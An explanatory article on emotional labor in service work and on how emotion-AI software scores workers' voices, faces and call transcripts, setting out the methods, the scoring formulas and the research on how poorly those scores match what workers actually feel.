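# AI Monitoring and Enforcement of Workers' Emotional Displays

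## Emotional labor and the rules about what workers must show

Emotional labor is the work of managing one's feelings, or the outward expression of them, because a job requires it. Flight attendants, nurses, cashiers and call-center agents all do it, and their employers have long supervised it by sending inspectors, reading customers' letters and listening in on calls. Employers can now do part of this supervision with emotion AI, software that infers or labels emotion from voices, faces, text or bodily signals. They can use the resulting scores to prompt workers on screen, grade their performance, and inform decisions about pay and hiring. Most of the terms used to discuss this come from sociology and psychology.

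A display rule is an employer's stated or unstated norm about which emotions workers must show or hide. For example, a customer might phone his internet provider because a technician has missed a third appointment, and call the agent an idiot. She is angry, with some reason, since she did not book the technician and cannot send one today. Her employer still expects her to sound warm, apologize and keep any irritation out of her voice. Employers write some display rules into training manuals, and workers pick up others by watching their colleagues.

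The agent can comply in two ways. In surface acting, she stays angry and changes only her voice. In deep acting, she tries to change the anger itself, perhaps by reminding herself that the man has now wasted three days at home, until she feels some sympathy and warmth follows. The caller may hear the same words in the same tone either way.

When an agent surface acts, the emotion she shows differs from the emotion she feels, a gap researchers call emotional dissonance. She may also feel like a fake after the call. This is a loss of felt authenticity, a worker's own sense that what she expresses matches who she is or how she feels. Perceived authenticity is the caller's judgment that the agent meant what she expressed, and she can fully convince the caller even when she feels like a fake.

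One such call probably does little harm, but thirty a day for two years might lead to burnout, a lasting response to job stress. Researchers usually measure burnout by whether workers feel emotionally exhausted, detached from the people they serve and less accomplished. They have linked surface acting most often to emotional exhaustion, the feeling of being emotionally drained by the job.

### Hochschild's flight attendants and bill collectors

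The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild coined the term "emotional labor" in *The Managed Heart* (1983). She sat in on classes at Delta Airlines' training center in Atlanta, where a pilot urged recruits to "really smile." She also interviewed twenty Delta officials, thirty flight attendants from several airlines and five bill collectors.

Hochschild compared the flight attendant with a boy who worked in a Victorian wallpaper factory, a case she took from Marx. The factory owner could count rolls of wallpaper, and whether the boy loved or hated making them made no difference to the product. An airline sells passengers a state of mind, so how an attendant offers the service is part of the service. Seeming to enjoy the job is therefore part of an attendant's work, and it is easier for attendants who do enjoy it.

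Delta therefore taught deep acting, though not under that name. At a compulsory yearly refresher, an instructor explained how she handled an "irate," the staff's word for an angry passenger. She pretended that something traumatic had happened in the person's life. She had once learned that a passenger who cursed at her and threatened to report her had just lost his son. Attendants could likewise think of a drunk as a child, or of a demanding passenger as someone afraid of flying. Hochschild noticed that the instructor spent almost no time on what had caused the worker's anger. During the lesson, an attendant near the back whispered that she was livid because some colleagues had skipped the session without penalty. The instructor responded to the rustling by describing how she had once talked herself out of being angry at a student.

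Bill collectors worked under the opposite display rule. They had to suppress sympathy for the debtor. A sign in one agency's back room read "Create Alarm." New collectors got about an hour of preparation, and the boss asked one novice whether he couldn't get madder than that. When a customer complained that a collector had slammed the phone down on her, the collector's boss laughed and patted him on the back. The display an employer may want as emotional labor can be warmth, menace or, from a judge or a therapist, very little visible emotion.

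Hochschild's central claim is that selling feeling can estrange workers from it. She treats emotion as a sense, like sight or hearing, with a "signal function" that helps people learn where they stand in a situation. An attendant's anger at a passenger who demands a smile is a clue to how he is treating her. If her employer trains her in deep acting, so that she regards her anger as a sign of oversensitivity, she may stop trusting the clue. If she uses surface acting instead, keeping the anger but faking a smile, she preserves the signal but risks thinking of herself as a phony, a word that came up constantly in the interviews.

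Hochschild worried about workers acting on terms that the company set and they could not influence, which is a narrower claim than many retellings suggest. She did not think that acting itself harms people. Stage actors do it with honor, and she found that deep acting could leave a flight attendant satisfied with how personal her service had been. During the 1970s, airlines moved to bigger planes and longer shifts but kept advertising sincere smiles. A Pan American union official calculated that flights with twelve or fourteen attendants would have needed twenty under the old ratio of staff to passengers. Many attendants responded by holding back feeling. They smiled less broadly and for less time, or went "into robot," as they put it. Hochschild thought that those who kept identifying wholeheartedly with the job were the most likely to burn out.

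Hochschild chose Delta because it demanded more of its attendants than other airlines did, and she described her book as a set of illustrated ideas rather than simply an empirical report. Her interviews are good evidence that estrangement occurs and of what it is like, but they cannot show how common it is, or whether surface acting causes burnout or merely accompanies bad jobs. Those questions mattered because, by her estimate, a third of American workers and half of working women held jobs that demanded substantial emotional labor.

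### Grandey's model

Researchers needed a definition of emotional labor that they could measure, and by the late 1990s they had several that conflicted. The organizational scholars Blake Ashforth and Ronald Humphrey defined it as visible behavior and argued that acting could become routine and effortless. Others defined it by how often the job required workers to meet customers, how intense and varied the required emotions were, and how much dissonance resulted. In *Emotion Regulation in the Workplace*, the psychologist Alicia Grandey (2000) put these elements in causal order. In her model, the demands of the job prompt emotional labor, which she defined as the process of regulating feelings and expressions to serve the organization's goals. Its immediate aim is an acceptable display, and its possible results are loyal customers or exhausted workers.

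Grandey drew on the psychologist James Gross, who had argued that people can intervene in an emotion at two points. They can intervene early by changing what gives rise to the emotion (antecedent-focused regulation), or late by changing the signs of an emotion already under way (response-focused regulation). Grandey classed deep acting as the first kind and surface acting as the second.

Gross listed four early tactics, but the insulted agent's job rules out two of them, because she cannot choose her callers or walk away from this one. She can still shift her attention, for example to something that cheers her up, or think of the caller as a man at the end of his patience. If neither works and she gets angry, she can only control how angry she sounds.

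Treating emotional labor as emotion regulation had practical advantages. Researchers could ask workers how often they faked an expression (surface acting) and how often they tried to feel it (deep acting), then compare the answers with exhaustion, job satisfaction or service quality. The model also allowed for both good and bad results, whereas dissonance is unpleasant more or less by definition. *The acceleration of emotional labor research* (2023), a review of the field, still defines emotional labor as the regulation of feelings and expressions to meet the interpersonal expectations of a work role.

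The theory of surface and deep acting is stronger than the questionnaires used to measure it. Grandey and Gabriel (2015), in *Emotional Labor at a Crossroads*, point out that questions about surface acting often also measure stress, and that questions about deep acting also measure motivation. Some of the correlation between surface acting and feeling bad may therefore come from the questionnaire. A worker who scores low on both kinds of acting could be naturally cheerful or could have given up on the display rule. A single rating also misses how quickly acting changes. In one simulation, participants rated their own acting while listening back to a difficult call they had just handled, and a system recorded their ratings every 200 milliseconds. Surface and deep acting rose and fell throughout the call, in a different pattern for each person.

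Focusing on the worker's inner process also tends to obscure the employer's role. *A revisionist history approach to the study of emotional labor* argues that recent researchers have paid too little attention to display rules and simply assume that "show positive, hide negative" still holds. Hochschild has made a related point about popular usage, which now stretches her term to cover housework and remembering birthdays. In an interview quoted by The Society Pages, she insisted that emotional labor is paid work for which people are "hired and monitored."

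### Supervision before software

Hochschild's original concept of emotional labor included monitoring. She said that jobs requiring it have three features: workers have contact with the public, they must produce an emotional state in someone else, and their employer controls their emotional activity through training and supervision. Doctors' and lawyers' jobs have only the first two, because no supervisor is on hand to check how they treat patients and clients.

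Airlines found it hard to supervise attendants' smiles cheaply. In 1980 Delta had 29 supervisors for its 2,000 Atlanta-based attendants, who did nearly all their work in the air, so the company relied on passengers. Complaints ("onion" letters) and compliments ("orchid" letters) went into personnel files, and supervisors punished or rewarded attendants based on them. Plainclothes supervisors also occasionally rode along unannounced. United sent its attendants passenger ratings twice a year, including ratings of whether they "seemed sincere." Inspectors for a published airline guide acted difficult on purpose to test whether the crew would stay good-humored.

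In 1982 six Winn-Dixie supermarkets in Florida had cashiers wear dollar bills pinned to their uniforms. A customer who did not get a friendly greeting and a sincere thank-you was supposed to get a dollar, and a cashier who gave away too many could expect a lecture. Other retailers hired mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and report back. Call-center supervisors listened to a sample of calls and graded them against a checklist. Workers sometimes fought these rules. Grandey mentions a lawsuit in which employees of a large grocery chain objected to compulsory smiling because, they said, it had led customers to sexually harass them.

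All of these methods caught only a fraction of what workers did. Between checks, an agent could let her voice go flat with a caller who didn't mind, and a bill collector could give an honest debtor more time. Software can score every interaction, during the call or shortly after it. An agent who disliked a supervisor's grade could ask him what he had heard, but she may never see the criteria that software uses.

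Workers had been losing control of these rules for some time. Hochschild found twenty-four "method analysts" at Delta whose job was to update forty-three procedure manuals for staff who dealt with the public. Scoring software continues that trend, but someone must now specify warmth precisely enough for a machine to detect it.

### What an employer may want to know

A score for the insulted agent's call could measure any of four things: her display, which is what she lets the caller hear; her feeling, which is anger; her stress, which is the strain the call puts on her; or the customer's reaction, which is whether he calms down and perhaps whether he renews his contract. Employers and vendors can easily confuse the four, but studies show that they do not always go together.

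Grandey and Gabriel note that in early field research, employees' expressions, as recorded by trained observers, were unrelated to the moods the employees reported. Workers were following the display rule, whatever they felt. Stress can also differ from both display and reported feeling. Grandey describes experiments in which Gross and a colleague showed people films meant to sadden or disgust them. Participants who suppressed their expressions looked less emotional, but they reported just as much emotion and were just as physiologically aroused. In the disgust experiment, other participants reinterpreted the film instead, a form of deep acting. They looked less disgusted and said they felt less disgusted, but their physiological signs were no lower. These were short laboratory tasks, and Grandey cautions that nobody in them had to hide one emotion while displaying another for a wage. They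 still show that a calm voice is weak evidence that a worker is calm.

In one study that Grandey cites, bank tellers who displayed more positive emotion had more satisfied customers. Other research suggests that customers can detect faked emotion and that they rate service lower when they judge it insincere. An employer who wants satisfied customers but measures only cheerfulness is assuming that one leads to the other, which is not always true.

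Monitoring means collecting information about workers' emotional displays, while enforcement means attaching a consequence to them, such as a prompt to sound friendlier, a lower grade, a change in pay or a rejected job application. Researchers call monitoring by technical means, whether continuous or by sampling, electronic performance monitoring. An employer can monitor without enforcing. For example, a company could monitor the tone of every call, discover that one billing error infuriates customers, and fix the error without ever mentioning tone to an agent. Winn-Dixie used dollar bills to enforce a display rule without any electronics. Monitoring may strain workers even when it has no consequences, and penalties may change their behavior even when checks are rare, so evidence about the effects of monitoring does not establish the effects of enforcement.

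The central question about enforcement is whether it changes what workers feel or only what they show. Suppose the agent loses part of her bonus whenever her voice goes flat. She can meet the target by surface acting or deep acting, and a score based only on her voice will reward both equally. It is not obvious which she will choose or which works better. Studies of people at work link deep acting more closely than surface acting to good displays, while laboratory experiments find that suppressing an expression changes the display more than rethinking the situation does. If enforcement mostly produces surface acting, workers will sound warm, as employers want, but experience the dissonance. If it produces deep acting, the dissonance may shrink, but the employer then influences the worker's anger as well as her voice, and Hochschild thought people had the most to lose from that kind of influence.

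## How software turns a voice, a face or a transcript into an emotion score

Suppose the caller from the earlier example has just insulted the agent by calling her an idiot. Over the next ten seconds, the agent says, "I'm sorry, I completely understand why you're upset," pauses, and adds that she can't send a technician today. The caller groans over her last few words. Technical papers from 2025 and 2026 describe how software can turn a recording like this into a score, though commercial products may differ in the details.

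### From a voice to a label

The software first needs to isolate the agent's voice. *Call2Instruct* (2026) describes a pipeline that converts call-center recordings to a uniform format, filters out background noise and automated menus, and puts the agent and the customer on separate channels. Engineers call this last step diarization.

A crude form of diarization assumes that the speaker changes at each pause. That would fail here, because the agent pauses in the middle of her turn and the caller groans without waiting for a pause. The tool in *What the Waveform Knows* (2026) uses this method unless its operator sets up a better one, and its dashboard shows which one it used. Better methods turn short stretches of speech into lists of numbers that capture what a voice sounds like, then group similar lists. *DiariZen Explained* (2026), a tutorial on one such system, uses 16-second windows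 that each start 1.6 seconds after the last, so most moments get about ten estimates of who is speaking. If diarization goes wrong, the caller's groan may count toward the agent's score.

Emotion models usually work on short clips. The method in *Unsupervised Emotion Pattern Discovery in Long-Form Speech via Acoustic Clustering* (2026) splits any stretch of speech longer than ten seconds at the word nearest its midpoint. If an agent apologizes and gives bad news in an answer slightly longer than ten seconds, the apology and the news could end up in different clips and get different scores.

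The software then measures the sound. For each vowel, *VowelPrompt* (2026) records the pitch (its average, whether it rises or falls, and how much it varies), the loudness, and the duration, which reflects pace and emphasis. A separate record of when anyone is speaking shows the pauses. *Towards interpretable emotion recognition* (2025) reviews studies that link higher average pitch to anger, fear and excitement, and lower pitch to boredom. Pitch therefore helps indicate how worked up someone sounds, but it can't distinguish a furious agent from a delighted one.

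Many current systems replace these hand-picked measurements with a learned representation. *MSF-SER* (2025) uses WavLM, a neural network trained on large amounts of speech, to turn sound into lists of 1,024 numbers, and a second network to represent the words. These numbers probably capture more than pitch and loudness do, but a score based on them is harder to contest. An agent whose supervisor says her pitch was flat can replay the call to check, but she can't check the learned numbers by listening.

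A classifier turns the representation into a label. The classifier in *EmotionAI* (2026) divides a total probability of 100% among four emotions for each clip: happy, angry, sad and neutral. It might give the agent's apology 45% neutral, 30% angry, 15% happy and 10% sad. Each figure estimates how likely that label is to fit the clip, so 30% angry does not mean that she is mildly angry. Because the list has no "tired," "sarcastic" or "warm," a tired voice has to be scored using the four available labels.

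Single clips are noisy, so some systems smooth the results. *Enriching Speech Emotion Representations with Conversational Context* (Peuvot, Besançon and colleagues, 2026) averages the representation of speech over a window of conversation. A simpler product could average the probabilities. If three neighboring clips have anger probabilities of 10%, 70% and 10%, the smoothed value is 30%. That helps if the middle score was a mistake, but it also hides a brief moment of real anger. *EmotionAI* combines each speaker's clips into indicators from 0 to 100. Because the classifier's errors carry over into these indicators, it displays them beside the clip-level evidence.

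### What the labels mean

The main alternative to category labels such as "angry" is to rate a voice on continuous scales, usually valence (how positive it sounds) and arousal (how energetic it sounds), and sometimes dominance (how much in control it sounds). Anger and excitement both have high arousal but differ in valence. Warmth is not one of the categories or scales, so an employer who wants it must decide whether it means "happy," positive valence with moderate arousal, or something else.

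Developers need labeled examples to train any of these systems. They can hire actors and use the emotion each actor is told to portray as the label. According to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), researchers have developed and tested most existing systems on recordings made under controlled or semi-controlled conditions, often with acted emotion. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), a review of the field, lists papers that give call screening as a motivation but rely on acted recordings, including a well-known set by German actors. Actors told to portray anger try to make it obvious, unlike an insulted agent who is trying to hide it.

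Developers can instead collect natural speech and ask listeners what emotions they perceive. The best-known collection is MSP-Podcast, built at the University of Texas at Dallas from podcast recordings. At least five people label each clip, and *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) gives the average as 6.7. Each labeler chooses a main emotion from eight plus "other," and rates valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7. Labelers can also pick secondary emotions, which *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) says include "frustrated" and "annoyed." These two probably come up more often in a call center than disgust or fear. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a record number of teams competing to predict both the emotion categories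 and the ratings from spontaneous speech.

If five listeners rate the agent's apology and three choose neutral, one happy and one angry, a majority vote labels the clip neutral. The listener who chose angry was right about what the agent felt, but training a model on the majority label treats that answer as wrong. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) keeps the disagreement by training on the full distribution, here 60% neutral, 20% happy and 20% angry. If the votes had split two, two and one, MSP-Podcast would have labeled the clip "mixed," and *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) discards such clips. Listeners may be especially likely to disagree about badly concealed anger, so discarding these clips could remove the examples most relevant to emotional labor.

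The labels record "perceived emotion," as *SHALA-LLM* (2026) puts it, because they come from listeners' votes and not from asking the speaker how she felt. A model that predicted the labels perfectly would predict those votes. If an agent's surface acting fools most listeners, the correct output is the emotion she faked. This suits an employer who wants to know what customers hear, but it does not justify claims to detect what workers feel.

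When listeners rate emotion on a scale, researchers also have to choose the cutoffs between labels. In *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (2025), Finnish listeners moved a slider between −1 (negative) and +1 (positive), and the researchers counted ratings above +0.08 as positive and ratings from −0.08 to +0.08 as neutral. A clip rated +0.07 and a clip rated +0.09 would therefore get different labels.

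Labels can also come from the situation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hide-and-seek*, had 31 call-center workers take calls from actors who behaved neutrally, shouted or swore. The researchers then trained models to detect the worker's "emotional workload," the effort of staying courteous, which they defined mainly by how the customer behaved. A model given only the customer's voice was 88% accurate, while one given only the worker's voice was 65% accurate. The workers may have hidden the strain well, but the comparison also favors the customer's voice because the label was based mainly on the customer's behavior.

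### Faces, and a workplace filmed for 30 months

A camera system works in much the same way. Software finds the face in a video frame, crops it and assigns an emotion label. Some systems first estimate muscle movements using the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a catalog of visible facial movements such as raising the corners of the lips. Others assign the label directly from the image. If the agent served customers over video and smiled while furious, either kind of system would probably label her happy.

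A Chinese technology company ran emotion-recognition software on its research and development staff from November 2021 to May 2024. *WELD* (Sun, 2026) presents the resulting dataset of 733,780 readings from 49 people. Four ceiling-mounted security cameras covered an open-plan office of about 60 desks. The software located each face, matched it to an identity and divided a total probability of 1 among seven emotions, at most once every ten seconds. It averaged about 14 readings per person per working hour, and three people account for more than half of the data.

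Sun calls this collection passive because employees only had to work in view of a camera, without filling in surveys or wearing sensors. The company had started the program to monitor wellbeing before the research began, and its yearly notice told staff that it could use the data for internal management. Sun reports that staff signed a revocable consent form each year and that those who declined faced no adverse consequences, but acknowledges that people may not feel free to refuse their employer. Outside researchers must agree not to use the data for employment decisions.

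Two trained FACS raters, who like the podcast listeners were judging expressions, labeled 1,000 frames and agreed with the software on 88% of them. Sun combined the seven probabilities into a single valence score using weights that included +1 for happy, −1 for sad and −0.5 for angry. The software tended to read neutral faces as angry, and gave "angry" an average probability of 0.194, about four times its share in standard benchmarks. At a weight of −0.5, this lowers the average score by almost 0.1, which is large compared with the weekday average of −0.14. Setting the anger weight to zero did not reverse any of the eleven analyses Sun checked, so trends may hold despite the error. Comparisons between people are less reliable, because average anger readings ranged from 0.10 to 0.36 and were highest for people with downturned mouths or thick brows.

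A software upgrade in 2023 accounts for 7.6% of the variation in daily scores, more than twice as much as the day of the week. Sun searched the group's scores for abrupt changes and found only one major one, on June 2, 2023. Sun attributes it to the upgrade, although the gap in the data that marks the upgrade began five weeks later. A manager who saw only the graph might have looked for something that upset the staff in June.

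Sun also tested whether people's first 30 days of readings predicted who would leave. One model ranked a random leaver above a random stayer 79% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. An analysis that allowed for how long each person had been in the data scored 52%. Neither figure is precise, because the test included only 27 people, but the gap between them is a good reason to distrust the higher one.

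### Grading the transcript

Other products score only the words, a difference that matters in European law. The simplest method is to count phrases. Genesys, a leading vendor of call-center software, sorts an agent's phrases into empathetic, neutral and unhelpful. Genesys' *Understand agent empathy analysis* gives the formula:

Empathy score = 100 × (empathetic phrases − unhelpful phrases) / (empathetic phrases + unhelpful phrases)

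Two empathetic phrases and three unhelpful ones give a score of −20. The company's examples of empathy include a sentence almost identical to the insulted agent's apology, and its examples of unhelpful behavior include "There is nothing we can do." She would score 0 for saying both and 100 for saying only the apology, even if there really is nothing the company can do. Neutral phrases do not count, so a twenty-minute call with one apology and no unhelpful phrases scores 100, the same as a call with ten apologies.

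According to Genesys' *Sentiment analysis*, the company's software estimates whether a customer left the call happy, so it gives later phrases more weight. Each positive or negative phrase counts as +1 or −1, multiplied by how far through the customer's side of the call it occurs. A late thank-you can therefore outweigh an early insult. The software adds these values and converts the total, x, to a score between −100 and +100 with the formula 100 × tanh(0.75x). A positive phrase halfway through and another nine-tenths of the way through give x = 1.4 and a score of 78. Employers can also add their own phrases and assign each a sentiment, as Genesys' *Work with sentiment analysis* explains.

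A customer's sentiment score can easily become part of how an agent is judged. Webex, another vendor, suggests using customer sentiment to add context to discussions of agents' performance. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) describes a Genesys report that adds the agent's and customer's scores together. In one call, the agent's words scored +27 and the customer's −30, so the conversation scored −3. An agent who spends the day calming people down could look worse on that total than one whose callers were already cheerful.

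Large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, can grade a transcript against a written checklist instead. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) lists 30 questions that call centers use to evaluate agents, each with sub-criteria. One is whether the agent listened actively, meaning that she acknowledged the customer's concern, confirmed she had understood it and said she was ready to help. The paper's prompt tells the model to find evidence for each sub-criterion, combine it into a rationale, state its confidence from 0 to 100 and then answer the question.

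In the insulted agent's ten seconds, the model could classify "I completely understand why you're upset" as acknowledgment. But the agent neither confirms that this is the third missed appointment nor offers help, so the model might output "no" with a confidence of 70. A human reviewer could reach the same verdict, but reviewers typically audit fewer than 5% of calls.

Several of the questions concern emotion. One asks whether the agent matched the customer's tone, and the model should answer no if she seemed "robotic, scripted, or overly formal." The model in this study has only a transcript, so it must infer tone from wording and could fail an agent who reads a compulsory script in a warm voice. Another question asks whether the customer had a positive experience with the agent, whether or not she solved the problem. The model should answer no if the customer clearly showed frustration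 with the interaction or its outcome, as the man with no technician almost certainly would. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also found that models sometimes give the opposite answer when only the agent's name or the intensity of her sympathy changes.

Grading every call is now cheap. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared thirteen language models with nine "decision models," which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each. On yes/no questions about service quality, the best of each kind matched the stored answers about 88% of the time, though nobody had documented how people produced those answers. The commercial decision models cost $0.09 to $0.23 per 1,000 requests, so ten requests about each of 1,000 calls would cost $0.90 to $2.30. When three of the stronger decision models were at least 90%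 confident, they were right 91–96% of the time on questions about service quality and required steps. An employer could accept the confident answers and send the rest to a stronger model. Laskar and colleagues recommend human review before any consequential use.

The cheaper decision model gives a worker less to dispute than the checklist prompt does. The checklist prompt produces quotations and a rationale, which she can compare with what she said, though the rationale may not fully reflect how the model reached its answer. The decision model gives her only "no" and a probability. Some systems combine words and sound. *EmotionAI* passes the transcript and the voice classifier's probabilities to three small language models, and instructs them to describe the emotions in ordinary language and cite the time of each passage. If the voice classifier wrongly detects anger, the language models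 can repeat the error in a fluent description of the agent's emotions.

### From one call to a monthly score

To grade an agent, an employer has to combine many scores into one. The simplest way is to take a weighted average twice. If a call's clips have scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the call's score is:

C = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If the agent takes m calls in a month, and each call has a weight v, her monthly score is:

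M = (v₁C₁ + v₂C₂ + … + vₘCₘ) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ)

Suppose three successive clips of the insulted agent's call score 40, 50 and 90 for warmth as she recovers. If the software weights the clips equally, the call scores 60. If it gives later clips more weight, using weights of 1, 2 and 3, the call scores about 68.

The choice of weights can also change who scores higher. Suppose she takes 100 calls in a month. Eighty go well and score 80, while twenty involve furious callers, score 40 and last three times as long. A colleague also takes 100 calls, all of average length, and scores 70 on each.

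| How the employer combines the calls | Insulted agent | Colleague | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, every call equal | 72 | 70 | Insulted agent |
| Average, weighted by length of call | 63 | 70 | Colleague |
| Share of calls scoring at least 60 | 80% | 100% | Colleague |
| Share of calls scoring at least 75 | 80% | 0% | Insulted agent |

Each of these rules is defensible. Weighting by length treats every minute of service alike, but it penalizes the agent for staying on the line with angry people. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 75 rewards excellence rather than consistency, and it takes the colleague from 100% to zero even though his voice is the same. None of the rules adjusts for who was calling. If the phone system sent her the twenty furious callers by chance, part of the difference between the two agents is luck.

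## How well the scores match feelings, and whom they misread

Even a carefully weighted monthly score is unreliable if the software mislabels the clips it is built from. Whether a label is wrong depends on what the employer wants to measure. Researchers can compare the label with what human listeners hear, to test whether the software measures the worker's display, or with the speaker's own report, to test whether it measures feeling. They can also check whether the label predicts an outcome, such as a complaint or a low rating. Software can pass the first test and fail the second, for example when the insulted agent hides her anger from every listener.

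### Agreement with human listeners

Most published results compare software with listeners, and researchers often report them as a macro-F1 score. For anger, precision is the share of clips the software calls angry that listeners also called angry. Recall is the share of the listeners' angry clips that the software finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each emotion, so fear counts as much as neutral even if it is much rarer. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among eight equally common emotions would score about 0.125.

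The best systems score about 0.4 on natural speech. The Interspeech 2025 challenge attracted 93 teams, according to Naini and colleagues, and its test set contained 400 podcast clips for each of eight emotions. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finished in the top three with a score just above 0.41. The winner of the previous challenge scored about 0.35.

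Accuracy, the share of clips labeled correctly, can make a system look better than macro-F1 does, because macro-F1 gives each emotion equal weight. On the clips that Feng and colleagues used for development, their system was 57% accurate but had a macro-F1 of only 0.43. Neutral, happy and angry clips were common in that set, so a system could be right fairly often by doing well on those three. An employer told that a product is "57% accurate" should ask which emotions it mislabels.

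The challenge was also easier than scoring calls in a call center in one respect. Its test set left out clips on which listeners could not settle on one emotion (*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, 2025). Such clips made up about 19% of the training data, and a product that scores every call has to label them too. But an employer may not need to tell contempt from disgust, and using fewer labels makes the task easier.

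Newer models that accept audio and answer questions in ordinary language still score lower than specialized systems at recognizing emotion in speech. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) tested many systems on the same 3,113 podcast clips. The best specialized system scored 0.402, while the best of six audio language models without special training scored 0.311. That model kept 84% of its score when given only the transcript, so it relied mostly on the words. On 17 other collections, where the words gave no clue to the emotion, the best audio language model scored 0.281 and the paper's own system scored 0.419. If an agent reads a compulsory apology in a furious voice, a model like this may well rate the speech as apologetic because of the words and miss the anger.

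These were fairly small open models, as were the two that *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested on 35 collections in 15 languages. Both did worse than older supervised systems on all 30 collections that allowed a comparison. Their results also depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. For one model, the gap between the best and worst prompt exceeded 20 points out of 100 on eleven collections and reached 49 on one. A vendor that rewrites its prompt could therefore change agents' scores even if the agents spoke exactly as before.

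Commercial models do somewhat better, depending on the test. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that they consistently score below small specialized models on the conventional datasets but are competitive on newer benchmarks designed for language models. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models, including small members of the GPT-5 family, on video with missing or degraded faces or sound. Poor cameras and dropped audio commonly cause such problems on video calls. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an F1 of 46.6 out of 100. When the face was degraded, removing the sound as well cut its score on a related measure from 49.8 to 37.3.

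Studies do report much higher figures, but many come from acted speech. The widely used model emotion2vec+ averaged 0.667 across 21 collections in the tests by Bellver-Soler and colleagues, helped by having 17 of them in its training data. It scored 0.235 on the natural podcast clips. *Unrequited Emotions* found that four of the six most popular datasets in its sample of 88 papers were acted. Three-quarters of the papers studied anger and only 3% studied frustration, which is probably the more common emotion on a support line.

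People are not especially good at recognizing emotion in speech either. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), which uses 6,902 clips of acted Italian speech, individual listeners named the intended emotion 66% of the time, even though the actors were trying to be understood. The most popular answer among five listeners was right 79% of the time. A human supervisor grading an agent's tone would also make many mistakes, though on far fewer calls than software does.

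### Agreement with the speaker's own report

Vendors and employers who claim to know how workers feel need evidence that scores match people's own reports of their emotions, and that evidence is much weaker than the evidence that scores match observers' ratings. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcasts and tested them on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own emotions just after talking. They measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and is around 0 when they are unrelated. For arousal, how energized someone is, a voice model's agreement was 0.48 with observers but 0.03 with the speakers themselves. For valence, how positive someone feels, the better models reached about 0.3 against the speakers' ratings.

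Human observers did no better. Agreement between their ratings of short segments of the monologues and the speakers' own ratings was −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence. Training the systems further on observers' labels would therefore not fix the problem.

The results were much better when speakers talked about things that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate each monologue's personal significance from 1 to 5. The same model's estimates of valence agreed with the speakers' reports at 0.8 at the highest level of significance, and agreement was close to zero at the lowest two. The model's significance ratings are a rough measure, but the pattern makes sense. It suggests that the estimates may be poor in call centers, where agents spend much of the day confirming account numbers and apologizing for problems they did not cause.

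*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), the closest study to a service setting, examined customers' emotions rather than workers'. Its 179 participants played customers in written chats with what they thought was a chatbot but was a human operator. They later labeled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three annotators labeled the same messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators agreed with each other at 0.61 but with the participants at only 0.21.

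For example, the annotators agreed almost perfectly about which messages expressed gratitude, presumably because customers had typed "thank you." But in 56% of the cases where either the annotator or the participant reported gratitude, only the annotator did. Participants were often just being polite. With fear and relief, by contrast, participants usually reported feelings that annotators had missed. An agent's courteous phrases are even less informative about her feelings than a customer's, because her employer requires them.

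Software can sometimes read feelings in text better than people do. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labeled the emotions in their own posts. Human annotators matched the posters' own labels with F1 scores of about 0.3, while language models that are now a couple of generations old scored 0.40. This result may not carry over to call-center agents, who have to hide their feelings from insulting callers, because people who post on social media usually want others to know how they feel.

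Few researchers have compared software's readings of workers' emotions with the workers' own reports. Kaur and colleagues did so in 2022. According to *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023), the usual measure, a person's dominant emotion, missed the nuances of expression at work and did not accurately match the self-reports. Later work has produced far more data but has not settled the question. Sun's office dataset, for example, includes no self-reports to check the readings against. El-Tawil and colleagues found only two audio datasets in which speakers had rated their own valence and arousal, and one of those was acted.

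### The dispute over facial expressions

Scientists have long argued about how closely facial expressions match feelings. Many people and some scientists believe that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have a characteristic expression. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that these expressions are much less dependable than this belief implies. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. At other times they cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* puts the figure at 30% for adults in urban cultures, and Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional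 upgrade* puts it at about a third for Americans.

Barrett argues that angry people often do not scowl, so software that looks for scowls will miss most anger. She adds that people also scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating, so the software will find anger where there is none. How often it does so depends on the setting. In an office of programmers who concentrate for hours and rarely lose their tempers, most scowls probably have nothing to do with anger.

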